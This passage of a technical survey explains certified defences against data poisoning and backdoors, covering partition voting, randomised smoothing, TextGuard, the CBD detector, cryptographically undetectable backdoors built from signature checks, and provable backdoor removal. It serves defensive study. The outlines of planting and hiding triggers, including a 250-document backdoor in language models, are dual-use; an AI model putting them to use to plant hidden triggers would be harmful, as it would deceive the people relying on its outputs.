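| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36 | 49.54 |

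In tests of purifiers, a typical CIFAR-10 attack poisons 500 images, more than 50 times the best median certificate. If the attacker alters existing images instead of adding new ones, each one counts as two changes, for a total of 1,000.

Adding classifiers doesn't solve the problem, because each one then learns from fewer images. With $k$ classifiers, the certificate can never exceed $k/2$, so a guarantee against 500 added images takes about 1,000 classifiers even if they all agree. Each would learn from only 50 images, or five per class, which works badly on CIFAR-10, as the table shows. Digits are much simpler, so 20 images per classifier are enough for an accurate vote.

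Purifiers kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90% in many tests with 500 poisoned images, but they have no proof of robustness. Voting among 50 classifiers provably protects against nine poisoned images, but lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

The median certificate is conservative for backdoors because it assumes the attacker can choose different poisoned samples for each test image, while a real backdoor has to work on many inputs with a single poisoned dataset. An attack that exceeds the certified limit may also fail. If 500 poisoned images are spread over 50 parts, each classifier trains on about ten, which may be too few to teach it the trigger. But they still make up 1% of each part, and the success of some image attacks seems to depend on the share of poisoned images as well as the number.

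### Learning more from fewer samples

If a classifier needs $n$ samples to learn a task, a dataset of $N$ samples supports at most $N/n$ classifiers, and their vote tolerates at most $N/(2n)$ changes. A better certificate therefore requires classifiers that learn from less data, or a better way to share the data among them. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several classifiers according to a fixed plan. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the improvement as modest in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*.

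Further changes to the voting scheme itself may bring little improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient learner. A constant factor could still matter in practice, and learners could become more data-efficient than today's.

Levine and Feizi show that a better learner can make the certificate much larger. A second version of their method assumes the attacker can change labels but not images, so every classifier can safely learn from all the images and needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 classifiers, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 rose to 392 changed labels, and the vote was 89.02% accurate. The certificate doesn't cover backdoors that put a trigger in the training images.

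Much of the recent progress is also on label attacks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses each classifier's internals to calculate how many changed labels it can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. This gives stronger certificates while splitting the training data into far fewer parts, but the calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide neural networks.

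*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) is about networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Simply splitting the labels into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20% on one dataset. Letting the classifiers label more examples for themselves and each other generally restored it to 70–80%. When the attacker could poison both labels and links, however, there was only enough data for about ten parts, and there was hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

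### Adding noise to the whole training set

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against adversarial examples. The defender adds different random noise to each of many copies of an input and returns the classifier's most common answer. The noise limits how far a small change to the input can shift the vote, so if the most common answer has a large enough lead, an attacker can't overturn it with a small change. The reasoning is the same as for the bound on a single noisy input.

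*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extends this to training data. It makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh noise to every image in each copy, and trains a model on each copy. Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so each model also adds its own fixed noise pattern to the test image. The final prediction is a vote across these separately trained models, rather than across several versions of one image.

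Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model trained this way chooses the leading class, and $p_B$ the probability that it chooses the runner-up. The defender estimates both from the votes, with a margin for sampling error. If the attacker changes training image $i$ by $\delta_i$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction is safe as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2} < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

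Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $r$ images carry the same trigger $\delta$, the left side is $\sqrt{r}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. Poisoning four times as many images therefore halves the maximum trigger size that the certificate covers.

RAB compares the poisoned data with the same data minus the trigger. If the attacker also changed labels, those labels are wrong in both versions, and the certificate doesn't undo the damage they cause.

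For CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 pretrained models on noisy copies of just 50 images. The trigger had a size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels in one colour of one pixel, and less than half a level if spread over the whole image. On triggered images that fooled an undefended model, about 24% of RAB's answers were correct and provably safe. Its accuracy on clean images was about 57%, compared with 60% without the defence.

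Most attacks use far stronger triggers. At the noise level of 0.2 that Weber and colleagues used, the right side of the inequality is only about 0.49 even if all 1,000 models agree, which covers a trigger of size 0.1 in at most 24 training images. If the attacker changes every value by 8/255 in 500 images, the left side is 38.9, and the defender would need noise almost 16 times as strong as the difference between black and white. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had also found that adding noise in this way has limited effect against backdoors.

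### Combining noise with random samples

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. If $m$ of the $n$ training images are poisoned, a sample of $b$ images contains $bm/n$ poisoned ones on average. The noise therefore has to hide the trigger in a few images instead of all $m$.

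The proof considers every number $s$ of poisoned images that a model might receive. Suppose the trigger changes each poisoned training image by at most $\varepsilon$ and the test image by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$. The total variation distance between the noisy data with and without the attack is then at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{b} \Pr(s)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon_{\text{te}}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

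The expression in brackets is the formula for a single noisy image, applied to $s$ training images and the test image together. If this distance is less than half the lead in the vote, the prediction can't change. Rose and Oprea also use other measures of distance that give stronger certificates.

The certificate compares a test image containing the trigger with the same image without the trigger, so it doesn't assume that the trigger would fail on a clean model. But it holds only for triggers up to a limited size.

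In one test, the models had to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and the trigger could change each image by at most 1, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. With 2% of the training images poisoned (about 260 of 13,007), more than 45% of the test images still had a provably safe and correct answer. RAB provided no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

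This is a large improvement over RAB, but there are only two digits to choose from, so a program that always output "1" would also have a certified accuracy of about half.

The noise helps only against small changes. In tests on MNIST with no trigger in the test image, limiting the change to each poisoned image to 2 gave almost the same certificate as allowing changes of any size. A change of 2 is the same as turning four black pixels white. For larger changes, the protection comes almost entirely from leaving poisoned images out of most samples.

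### TextGuard: splitting sentences instead of datasets

For text, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a hash function to assign every word in the language to one of $m$ groups. It splits each training sentence into $m$ fragments, one per group, all with the original label, and trains one classifier on each group's fragments. At use, it splits the input in the same way and takes a vote among the classifiers.

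The same word always goes to the same group. If the trigger is "cf", it can affect only one classifier, however many training sentences contain it. A trigger of $e$ words affects at most $e$ classifiers, and the formula for $\rho$ now gives the number of words a trigger can contain without changing the prediction. TextGuard also sorts the words in each fragment into a fixed order, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging a sentence.

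With 10% of the training sentences poisoned and a one-word trigger, certified accuracy was 36.18% on film reviews, 60.06% on a set of offensive and inoffensive posts, and 74.98% on news articles on four topics. Deep Partition Aggregation certified nothing in the same tests. Even with 1% poisoning, the posts would include about 58 poisoned sentences, so Deep Partition Aggregation would need at least 116 classifiers, each trained on very little data.

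The protection weakens quickly as triggers get longer. With seven groups, certified accuracy on the posts was 56.20% for one trigger word, 32.21% for two and 12.32% for three. As with RAB, wrong labels still reduce accuracy, even without a trigger in the input. When the share of poisoned sentences rose from 10% to 30%, accuracy on such inputs fell from 76.09% to 38.97%.

The most accurate version of TextGuard has no certificate. In this version, Pei and colleagues give each classifier the whole test sentence in its normal order, because fragments of shuffled words are hard to understand. It was 89.46% accurate on film reviews and cut the success rate of the syntactic attack by Qi, Li and colleagues from 89.14% to 35.42%. That attack would violate the certified version's assumptions, because the attack's paraphraser can add and delete words as well as reorder them.

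### The cost in models

Training many small classifiers can be quick. Levine and Feizi's reported training times add up to about 75 minutes on one graphics card for 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers, and about five hours for 1,000. RAB takes more compute because each model trains on a noisy copy of the whole training set. Rose and Oprea trained 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST. TextGuard uses only three to nine models. The defender also has to run every input through all the models.

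Certification would be much less practical for large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To certify a prediction against 250 added documents, Deep Partition Aggregation would need at least 500 separately trained models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text. It would also need a way to vote on open-ended answers.

The loss of accuracy can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Severi and colleagues rule out certified defences for security products such as malware detectors, where false alarms disrupt customers' work. Malicious samples are also often scarce, so splitting them among many classifiers leaves each with very few.

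### When the attacker supplies the model

Deep Partition Aggregation, RAB and TextGuard all assume that the defender trains the models honestly. An attacker who supplies the models can put the same backdoor in every one, and they will all vote for the attacker's answer.

Smoothing a finished model's inputs does not avoid this problem, even though the defender only has to query the model. Smoothing assumes that the model is right about most inputs near the one in question. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, an attacker can choose an input and corrupt the model's answers throughout its neighbourhood. This changes the model's overall accuracy very little, because the neighbourhood is such a small part of all possible inputs.

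Every noisy copy of the chosen input then gets the attacker's answer. The vote is unanimous, so the formula gives a large certificate. The certificate is valid because small changes to the input don't alter the prediction, but the prediction is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can also defeat this kind of smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data. Self-correction can work where smoothing fails because it queries the model at random points from the whole range of inputs instead of nearby ones.

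### A certified detector

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers a guarantee for the supplied-model setting, but the guarantee is for a detector that flags whole models. The defender needs a small set of clean images.

CBD takes one image from each class, makes many noisy copies of each, and records how often the model assigns them to each class. It averages these shares over the images and uses the largest average as the model's score. A model without a backdoor mostly assigns noisy copies of images from different classes to different classes, so no class dominates. If a faint trigger works reliably even under noise, the region the model assigns to the target class reaches close to ordinary images, and some of their noisy copies fall into it, which raises the score. To set a threshold, CBD trains a few models on the clean images and computes their scores.

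CBD is certain to flag a backdoored model if

$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s^*)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, $\pi$ is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that go to the target class for any of those images, and $s^*$ is the threshold. With noise of 0.5, a share of 95% and a threshold of 0.6, the guarantee covers triggers up to a size of about 0.7. A faint trigger that survives noise well is therefore the easiest to guarantee against.

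The false-alarm rate also has a limit, provided that clean models generally score no higher than the small models used to set the threshold. With a target rate of 5% and many small models, the limit is close to 5%. Xiang and colleagues sometimes discard the highest scores as outliers to catch more backdoors, and discarding the top fifth raises the limit to 24%. The false-alarm rates they measured were much lower, between 0% and 10%.

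The tests of CBD used attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time and whose triggers were random patterns with an L2 norm of at most 0.75. On CIFAR-10, CBD flagged 98% of the backdoored models, and the same share met the condition for guaranteed detection. On Tiny ImageNet, it flagged 72%, and only 40% met the condition. Turning a two-by-two patch from black to white is a far larger change, by the same measure, than any trigger in these tests.

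Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or several target classes. They could check the condition only because they knew the triggers. A defender with an unknown model can't check it, because they don't know $\Delta$ or $\pi$. If CBD raises no alarm, the defender can rule out only backdoors that meet the condition. The model may still contain a backdoor with a larger trigger or one that noise easily disrupts.

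## Removing a backdoor without detecting it: what can be proved

Even a better detector than CBD would miss some backdoors. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in some kinds of model that no efficient test can find unless it can break standard cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues later showed that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without finding it.

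### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax office that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The supplier has built the model so that it will approve any return given the right small change, perhaps just writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Finding the right change for a given return requires a secret key that only the supplier has, and the supplier can sell these changes to tax evaders.

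*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 2022 construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In outline, the backdoored model checks whether the fine details of an input encode a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it gives the attacker's answer; otherwise it answers as the original model would. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so a defender who can only query the model has no practical way to find such an input.

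A defender who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. The 2022 paper also gives a construction in which even a defender with full access to the model can't efficiently distinguish it from one without a backdoor.

These results don't rule out removal. One of the 2022 authors, Or Zamir, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

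### Correcting a program by asking it other questions

The method of removal comes from work in the 1980s on getting correct answers from a program that is only mostly correct. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts modulo $n$, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

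$$C(x,y) = P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big)$$

The random number $u$ cancels out. Modulo 100, for example, 37 + 85 is 22. If $u$ is 60, the program adds 60 to 37 to get 97, subtracts 60 from 85 to get 25, and adds 97 and 25 to get 22.

All three calls are correct about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$. That is worse than the program's usual 85%, but the user can repeat the calculation with a new $u$ each time and take the most common answer, without finding out which inputs the program gets wrong. Running the program again on the original input would only repeat any error. With 101 repetitions, the correct answer fails to get a majority about 1% of the time, and with 301, only a few times in 100,000.

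This version wouldn't stop an attacker, because it relies on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker could corrupt sums starting with 37 by making the program wrong on 37 + $u$ for every $u$. Modulo 100, that affects only 100 of the 20,000 possible questions, but one of the three calls would always return a wrong answer. A defence against backdoors needs each query, taken alone, to look like a random draw from all possible inputs, whichever input the defender wants to answer. An attacker who corrupts only a small share of inputs can then affect only a small share of the queries.

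### What counts as removing a backdoor

Many models can have the same overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among them. Their defender replaces that choice with one the attacker can't influence.

For each population of inputs and labels, the defender defines a distribution $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$ of clean models without reference to the supplied model. It could be, for instance, the range of models that an honest training run might produce. A procedure for removing backdoors, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a mitigator, takes the supplied model $f$ and produces a new one. Let $\mathcal{G}_f$ be the distribution of its output. In the strongest version of the definition, the mitigator is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate $f$,

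$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{G}_f,\ \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}) \le \mu(s)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, and $\mu(s)$ quickly becomes negligible as $s$, the amount of computation the defender uses, grows. The attacker's choice of $f$ therefore has almost no effect on the new model. The new model must also be accurate.

The definition doesn't guarantee a correct answer to every input, since even an honestly trained model makes mistakes. An attacker could still search for adversarial examples that the clean model gets wrong, but can no longer decide in advance what the model's mistakes will be.

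A defender could meet the definition by discarding the supplied model and training a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it uses fewer resources than that. A global mitigator produces a new model, while a local mitigator answers one input as the clean model would, which can take far fewer resources. Both only need to query the supplied model.

The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random labelled examples. The true labels must also follow a suitable pattern, which the defender usually has to assume. The attacker may control the model but not the population that the examples come from, so the guarantee does not hold if an attacker has poisoned the defender's own examples.

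### Extrapolating from distant points

The simplest local mitigator is for labels that are numbers and depend almost linearly on $n$ features. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region, one with no dents or holes. To answer an input $x^*$, the defender picks a random point $x$ in the region and draws a line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the region's edge. The defender then picks another point $x'$ on that line. If $r$ and $r'$ are the distances of $x$ and $x'$ from $x^*$, a straight line through the model's two answers predicts the answer at $x^*$:

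$$g = \frac{r\,f(x') - r'\,f(x)}{r - r'}$$

The defender repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median of the predictions.

Randomised smoothing fails when the attacker has corrupted every answer near $x^*$, but the queries here rarely land that close. In a ball with 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. An attacker who corrupts just 1% of the inputs could therefore give false answers everywhere except in that outer shell, and the defender can still use the shell to recover a good answer at the centre.

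Choosing $x'$ evenly along the line would spoil this, because it would land too often near $x^*$. The defender instead chooses its distance with density

$$q(r') = \frac{n\,(r')^{n-1}}{t^n}$$

where $t$ is the length of the line. This strongly favours points near the edge. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that $x'$, like $x$, is then a uniformly random point of the region when taken on its own. The two points are related only through the line they share.

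The theorem requires both the supplied model and some exactly linear function to be within $\delta/20n$ of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. At every input, including any the attacker chose, the mitigator's answer is then within $\delta$ of that linear function's value, except with negligible probability.

The limit of 99% comes from counting the pairs that can go wrong. At each of the two points, the model or the linear function may be too far from the label. Each of these four failures has a chance of at most 1%, so at most 4% of pairs are bad. The defender also discards pairs of points that are too close together to extrapolate from, but keeps at least one pair in eight on average. Even if all the bad pairs are among those kept, they make up at most about 32% of them. Because this is less than half, the median stays within the permitted range.

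### The precision this demands

Suppose there are 100 features and the defender wants an answer within 0.1 of the linear function's value. The supplied model must then be within $0.1/2{,}000 = 0.00005$ of the true label on at least 99% of inputs.

The model has to be so precise because random points in 100 dimensions are nearly all far from $x^*$ and at similar distances from it. If the distances are 0.98 and 0.99, the prediction is $99f(x) - 98f(x')$. An error of 0.0001 in each answer can then shift the prediction by almost 0.02. The pairs the defender keeps can multiply errors by up to about $8n$, or 800 in this example.

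The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features. With $s = 20$, the defender makes 12,800 queries whether there are 100 features or a million. The mitigator also needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a linear function from scratch takes more of them as the number of features grows.

The method saves little with only 100 features, because the defender still needs labelled examples to check the supplied model's accuracy. If the defender finds no large error in about 300 examples, they can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 1% of inputs. But a linear function of 100 features has only 101 coefficients, so the same 300 examples could be enough to fit one directly. The method is more attractive with many thousands of features, although the supplied model must then be even more precise.

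The attacker also keeps some influence, because the theorem allows any answer within $\delta$ of the linear function. If a bank refuses loans to applicants who score above 0.5, moving a score from 0.45 to 0.55 could change its decision. Random rounding can limit this influence, but it makes the answers much less accurate. Rounding to a grid with spacing $10\delta$ reduces the attacker's effect on the distribution of answers to a total variation distance of about 0.1, but the answer may be wrong by $11\delta$.

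Goldwasser and colleagues have a better method for labels that are exactly linear apart from independent random noise. They show that an attacker can bias the extrapolated answers only by making the model's errors change steadily with distance from $x^*$, and that this shifts all the answers by the same amount. The defender estimates the shift by comparing the model's output with true labels at random points, then subtracts it. The corrected answers equal the linear function's on average, though the attacker can still make individual answers vary more. Errors also grow by a factor of roughly $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, which for 100 features is about 63 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

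In its last step, this method splits the corrected answers into batches, takes the median of each batch, and averages the medians. The more common procedure averages each batch and then takes the median of the averages, but that fails if bad values are common. If a third of the values are bad, more than half of all batches of two contain at least one, and a single extreme value can ruin a batch's average.

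### Curved functions need far more precision

The same approach works if the labels follow a polynomial of degree $d$. The defender queries $d+1$ points on each line instead of two, fits a curve through the answers, and evaluates it at $x^*$. The supplied model must be more precise by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$.

For a quadratic function of 100 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the constants in the proof require the model to be within about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ of the true label on most inputs. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit or lower-precision arithmetic, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. A network with outputs close to 1 therefore couldn't represent the labels accurately enough.

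A better algorithm can remove only part of this cost. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a function that is zero everywhere with

$$h_1(x) = \left(1 - \lVert x\rVert^2\right)^{d/2}$$

on a ball of radius 1. For 100 features and $d = 2$, the second function is within 0.1 of zero on more than 99% of the ball, but it equals 1 at the centre. A supplied model that always outputs zero would look accurate in either case. A defender who can only query it has no way to know whether the true answer at the centre is 0 or 1. Any method that recovers the true function therefore needs precision that grows as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $d$.

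### Fourier-heavy functions

The strongest theorem is for inputs made of $n$ yes-or-no features, written as $+1$ or $-1$, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of products of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

Each $S$ is a subset of the features, and $\hat f(S)$ is the weight of their product. Goldwasser and colleagues call a function $\tau$-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least $\tau$ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a few yes-or-no questions, and functions that depend on only a few features.

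Suppose the true labels are within a mean squared error of $(\tau/6)^2$ of a $\tau$-heavy function $h$, and the supplied model $f$ is within the same error of the true labels. Then each weight of $f$ differs from the corresponding weight of $h$ by at most $\tau/3$. Products that have no weight in $h$ therefore have at most $\tau/3$ in $f$, while all the others have at least $2\tau/3$. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the large weights by querying the model, without checking all $2^n$ products.

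The resulting list is almost certain to be the same for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. The defender keeps the list, which has at most $4/\tau^2$ entries, and estimates each weight from correctly labelled examples. The defender uses the supplied model only to identify which products matter. This global mitigator meets the strict definition based on total variation distance, and it works even if no efficient test could have revealed the backdoor.

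For some functions, this is much faster than learning from scratch. A known method for learning a decision tree of depth $\log_2 n$ over $n$ features takes time that grows with $n^{\log_2 n}$, which is about $10^{30}$ for 1,024 features. The mitigator's running time grows only as a fixed power of $n$.

Again, the supplied model has to be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no labels, the permitted error rate is $(\tau/12)^2$. A tree of depth 10 on 1,024 features may have weights as small as $2/1{,}024$, so the supplied model can be wrong on at most one input in about 38 million. The limit is looser for very shallow trees. At depth three, the weights are at least a quarter, so the model can be wrong on at most one input in 2,304.

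### Why the true labels matter

No mitigator can be more efficient than retraining for every task. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 result by Feldman on whether choosing its own questions helps a learner. Suppose a mitigator worked for every population. A learner with no supplied model could collect a large enough set of labelled examples, treat it as the entire population, and use it to answer the mitigator's queries. The learner would then get the mitigator's result from ordinary examples alone, so the supplied model would have saved almost nothing.

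The argument doesn't apply when the inputs have to be uniform, because a finite set of examples isn't uniformly distributed over the whole region. It therefore doesn't contradict the theorems on linear and Fourier-heavy functions.

Even when the inputs are uniform, the labels need to follow a pattern. If each label were set by an independent coin toss, the model's answer to one input would give no information about the label of any other. A mitigator could do no better than memorise the answers it had seen and guess the rest, and a learner with a similar number of labelled examples could do just as well. Modular addition is easy to correct because its answers are closely related, and a defender has to know of some such relation before using this approach.

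### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues also study an attacker who can change the model at will, but their defender has to flag triggered inputs. Their setting is a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an original function $f$ from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that population.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
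4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and draw random examples labelled by it. Because the function has only two possible outputs, a defender who detects a triggered input also knows what the original function would have output, so detecting the input and correcting it are the same task in this game.

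It matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before learning the trigger. Consider the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original function that outputs 1 at the trigger and a "backdoored" version that outputs 1 at another input chosen at random. Whether given the original or the backdoored version, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no defence could do better than guessing.

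If computing time is unlimited, the best possible chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for large VC dimensions, the defender's best chance is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker changes one input in a million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 games, give or take that factor. If the attacker can change several per cent of inputs, the defender may do no better than guess.

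The defender's winning strategy is a vote, much like the one in Deep Partition Aggregation. The defender draws a sample small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, then uses it to predict the output for the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the function's output.

Defenders with limited computing time can't always protect against backdoors. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that a learner can learn efficiently, and some that it can't. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically any yes-or-no computation that a computer can run in reasonable time. When inputs are uniformly distributed, polynomial-size decision trees are easier to defend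 than to learn, because the defence takes only as long as evaluating one tree.

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the suspect input but assume the population is outside the attacker's control. In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the population and the trigger is random. A random trigger fits the tax evader poorly, because he needs a particular return to pass. But the game doesn't require the labels to follow a linear or polynomial pattern, only that the class of functions isn't too rich.

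### When correcting an input also means detecting it

The game has only two possible answers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) considers more general tasks, with a defender who trains the model honestly and an attacker who only sends inputs. An earlier version of the paper, by Gluch and Goldwasser, compared two kinds of defence. In both, the defender publishes a model $f$, and the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs $\mathbf{x}$. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the batch if $f$ gets too many of the inputs wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may give new answers $\mathbf{y}$ and must flag the batch only if too many of these are wrong.

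This kind of mitigation can still flag inputs, so it isn't quite a transforming defence. A defence that never flags is a special case where the new answers must be good enough on their own.

For classification, where each input has exactly one right answer, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a task has one kind of defence if and only if it has the other:

- To turn detection into mitigation, return $f$'s answers along with the detector's flag.
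- To turn mitigation into detection, flag the batch if the mitigator flags it, or if $\mathbf{y}$ and $f(\mathbf{x})$ differ on more than a share $4\varepsilon$ of the inputs.

The comparison works because two sets of answers that are nearly all correct must nearly all agree. On an ordinary batch, $f$ and the mitigator are each wrong on at most about $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs, so they disagree on at most $4\varepsilon$. If an attack makes $f$ wrong on more than $7\varepsilon$ and the two still disagree on at most $4\varepsilon$, the mitigator must be wrong on more than $3\varepsilon$, which its own guarantee makes unlikely. Do and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to flag images whose label changes after purification.

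The conversion weakens the guarantee. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the detector is guaranteed to be reliable only against attacks that make $f$ wrong on more than 7% of a batch. The bound on false alarms rises to eight times the original failure rate $\delta$. Apart from these losses, any classification task that can be defended by correcting can also be defended by flagging.

### A task that only mitigation can defend

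When an input has many acceptable answers, two good answers can be completely different, so disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task of this kind in which mitigation works but detection doesn't.

Each training example in the task contains digital signatures that nobody can forge. An input on level $\ell$ includes a proof that its maker has $\ell$ different signatures, and the proof doesn't reveal them. A valid answer is a proof for at least $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$ signatures. Half of natural inputs are on level 1, a quarter on level 2, and so on, so a level above 20 comes up about once in a million. A model therefore needs few signatures to do well on natural inputs. Half of the inputs are also encrypted, which hides their level.

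To defeat a detector, the attacker starts by running the published model on an easy input. Each valid answer can serve as a harder input, so the attacker keeps feeding answers back until the model fails. Each step raises the difficulty level by its square root, so reaching level 10,000 takes only about 200 steps. The attacker then encrypts the input on which the model failed. It looks like any other encrypted input, so the detector can't flag it without also flagging natural ones.

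The defender mitigates by collecting more signatures after receiving the input. Suppose the defender's budget is about 10,000 training examples and the attacker can collect up to 2,500. The attacker can't make an input above level 2,500, and a valid answer to an input at that level needs 2,550 signatures. The defender has privately kept 2,500 signatures from training, so it needs only 50 more. A special form of encryption lets the defender compute the answer without decrypting the input.

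A detector could run the same computation and produce the same answer, but it still could not determine whether the published model's answer was wrong.

### What remains in the new version

The October 2026 version has a new title and framing, and a third author, Struss. Gluch and colleagues now ask when an attacker with more computing power can find a single attack that fools every defender. They use the term "active adversarial defence" for a defence that does extra work after seeing the input, and present its advantage as evidence that more computation at the time of use can make a model more robust.

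The main comparison between detection and mitigation still holds. The signature task remains, alongside a new one in which the defender needs extra computing time instead of extra examples. For classification, Gluch and colleagues again turn an active defence into one that relies on the published model and a flagging rule. The rule uses a private coin toss to decide whether to copy the active defence's flags or to flag inputs where the published model's answers differ from the active defence's.

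However, a rule now only has to flag attacks at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs, whereas the earlier, stricter version required it to flag harmful batches reliably and natural ones rarely. A noticeable difference over many inputs wouldn't help much in deciding whether to trust a single answer.

Gluch and colleagues also prove that every classification task learnable within a certain budget has either an attack that fools all defenders who have roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources, or a defence that withstands all attackers who have roughly the square root of the defender's. The guarantees can be weak. In one example, the defence only ensures that an attack either causes errors on at most 54% of inputs or changes the rate of flags by at least 0.1 percentage points.

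### An honest trainer and a malicious one

The equivalence between detection and mitigation is consistent with the existence of undetectable backdoors that a defender can remove, because the results involve different attackers, as the table shows, and detecting different things.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues | Gluch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the model | Attacker | Attacker | Defender |
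| Who chooses the population | Nature | Attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the suspect input | Attacker | Chance | Attacker |
| What the defender can use | Queries and, in some methods, labelled examples | The model's full description and examples it has labelled | Private training records and fresh examples |
| What the defender returns | An answer | A flag | A flag, or an answer and possibly a flag |

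The 2022 backdoors are undetectable to someone who examines the model without a triggered input. Gluch and colleagues ask whether a defender can recognise a harmful input after the attacker has sent it. A defender might be able to do that even if they can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

In the Fourier-heavy case, the defender could build a clean model, run it alongside the supplied one and flag every input on which they disagree. This would catch a triggered input whenever the trigger makes the supplied model's answer differ from the clean model's. It wouldn't prove that the supplied model has a backdoor, because two models without backdoors also disagree sometimes.

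The proof of equivalence doesn't fully apply when the supplier is malicious, because it assumes that the mitigator's answers to the attacker's inputs are mostly correct. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that the answers are close to those of a clean model, and a clean model could be wrong on those inputs. The separation doesn't apply either, because the defender in the signature task relies on a private record of an honest training run, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have.

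### Why photographs and text don't fit

None of these papers shows that an image or text task meets the assumptions for provable removal. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether suitable patterns are common in real data.

Uniform inputs are already a problem for images, because almost every image is meaningless noise when all combinations of pixel values are equally likely. The linear and polynomial methods would query the model on this noise, which has no true label and on which nobody has checked the model's accuracy. Ordinary photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a straight line between two of them passes through blends that are not ordinary photographs.

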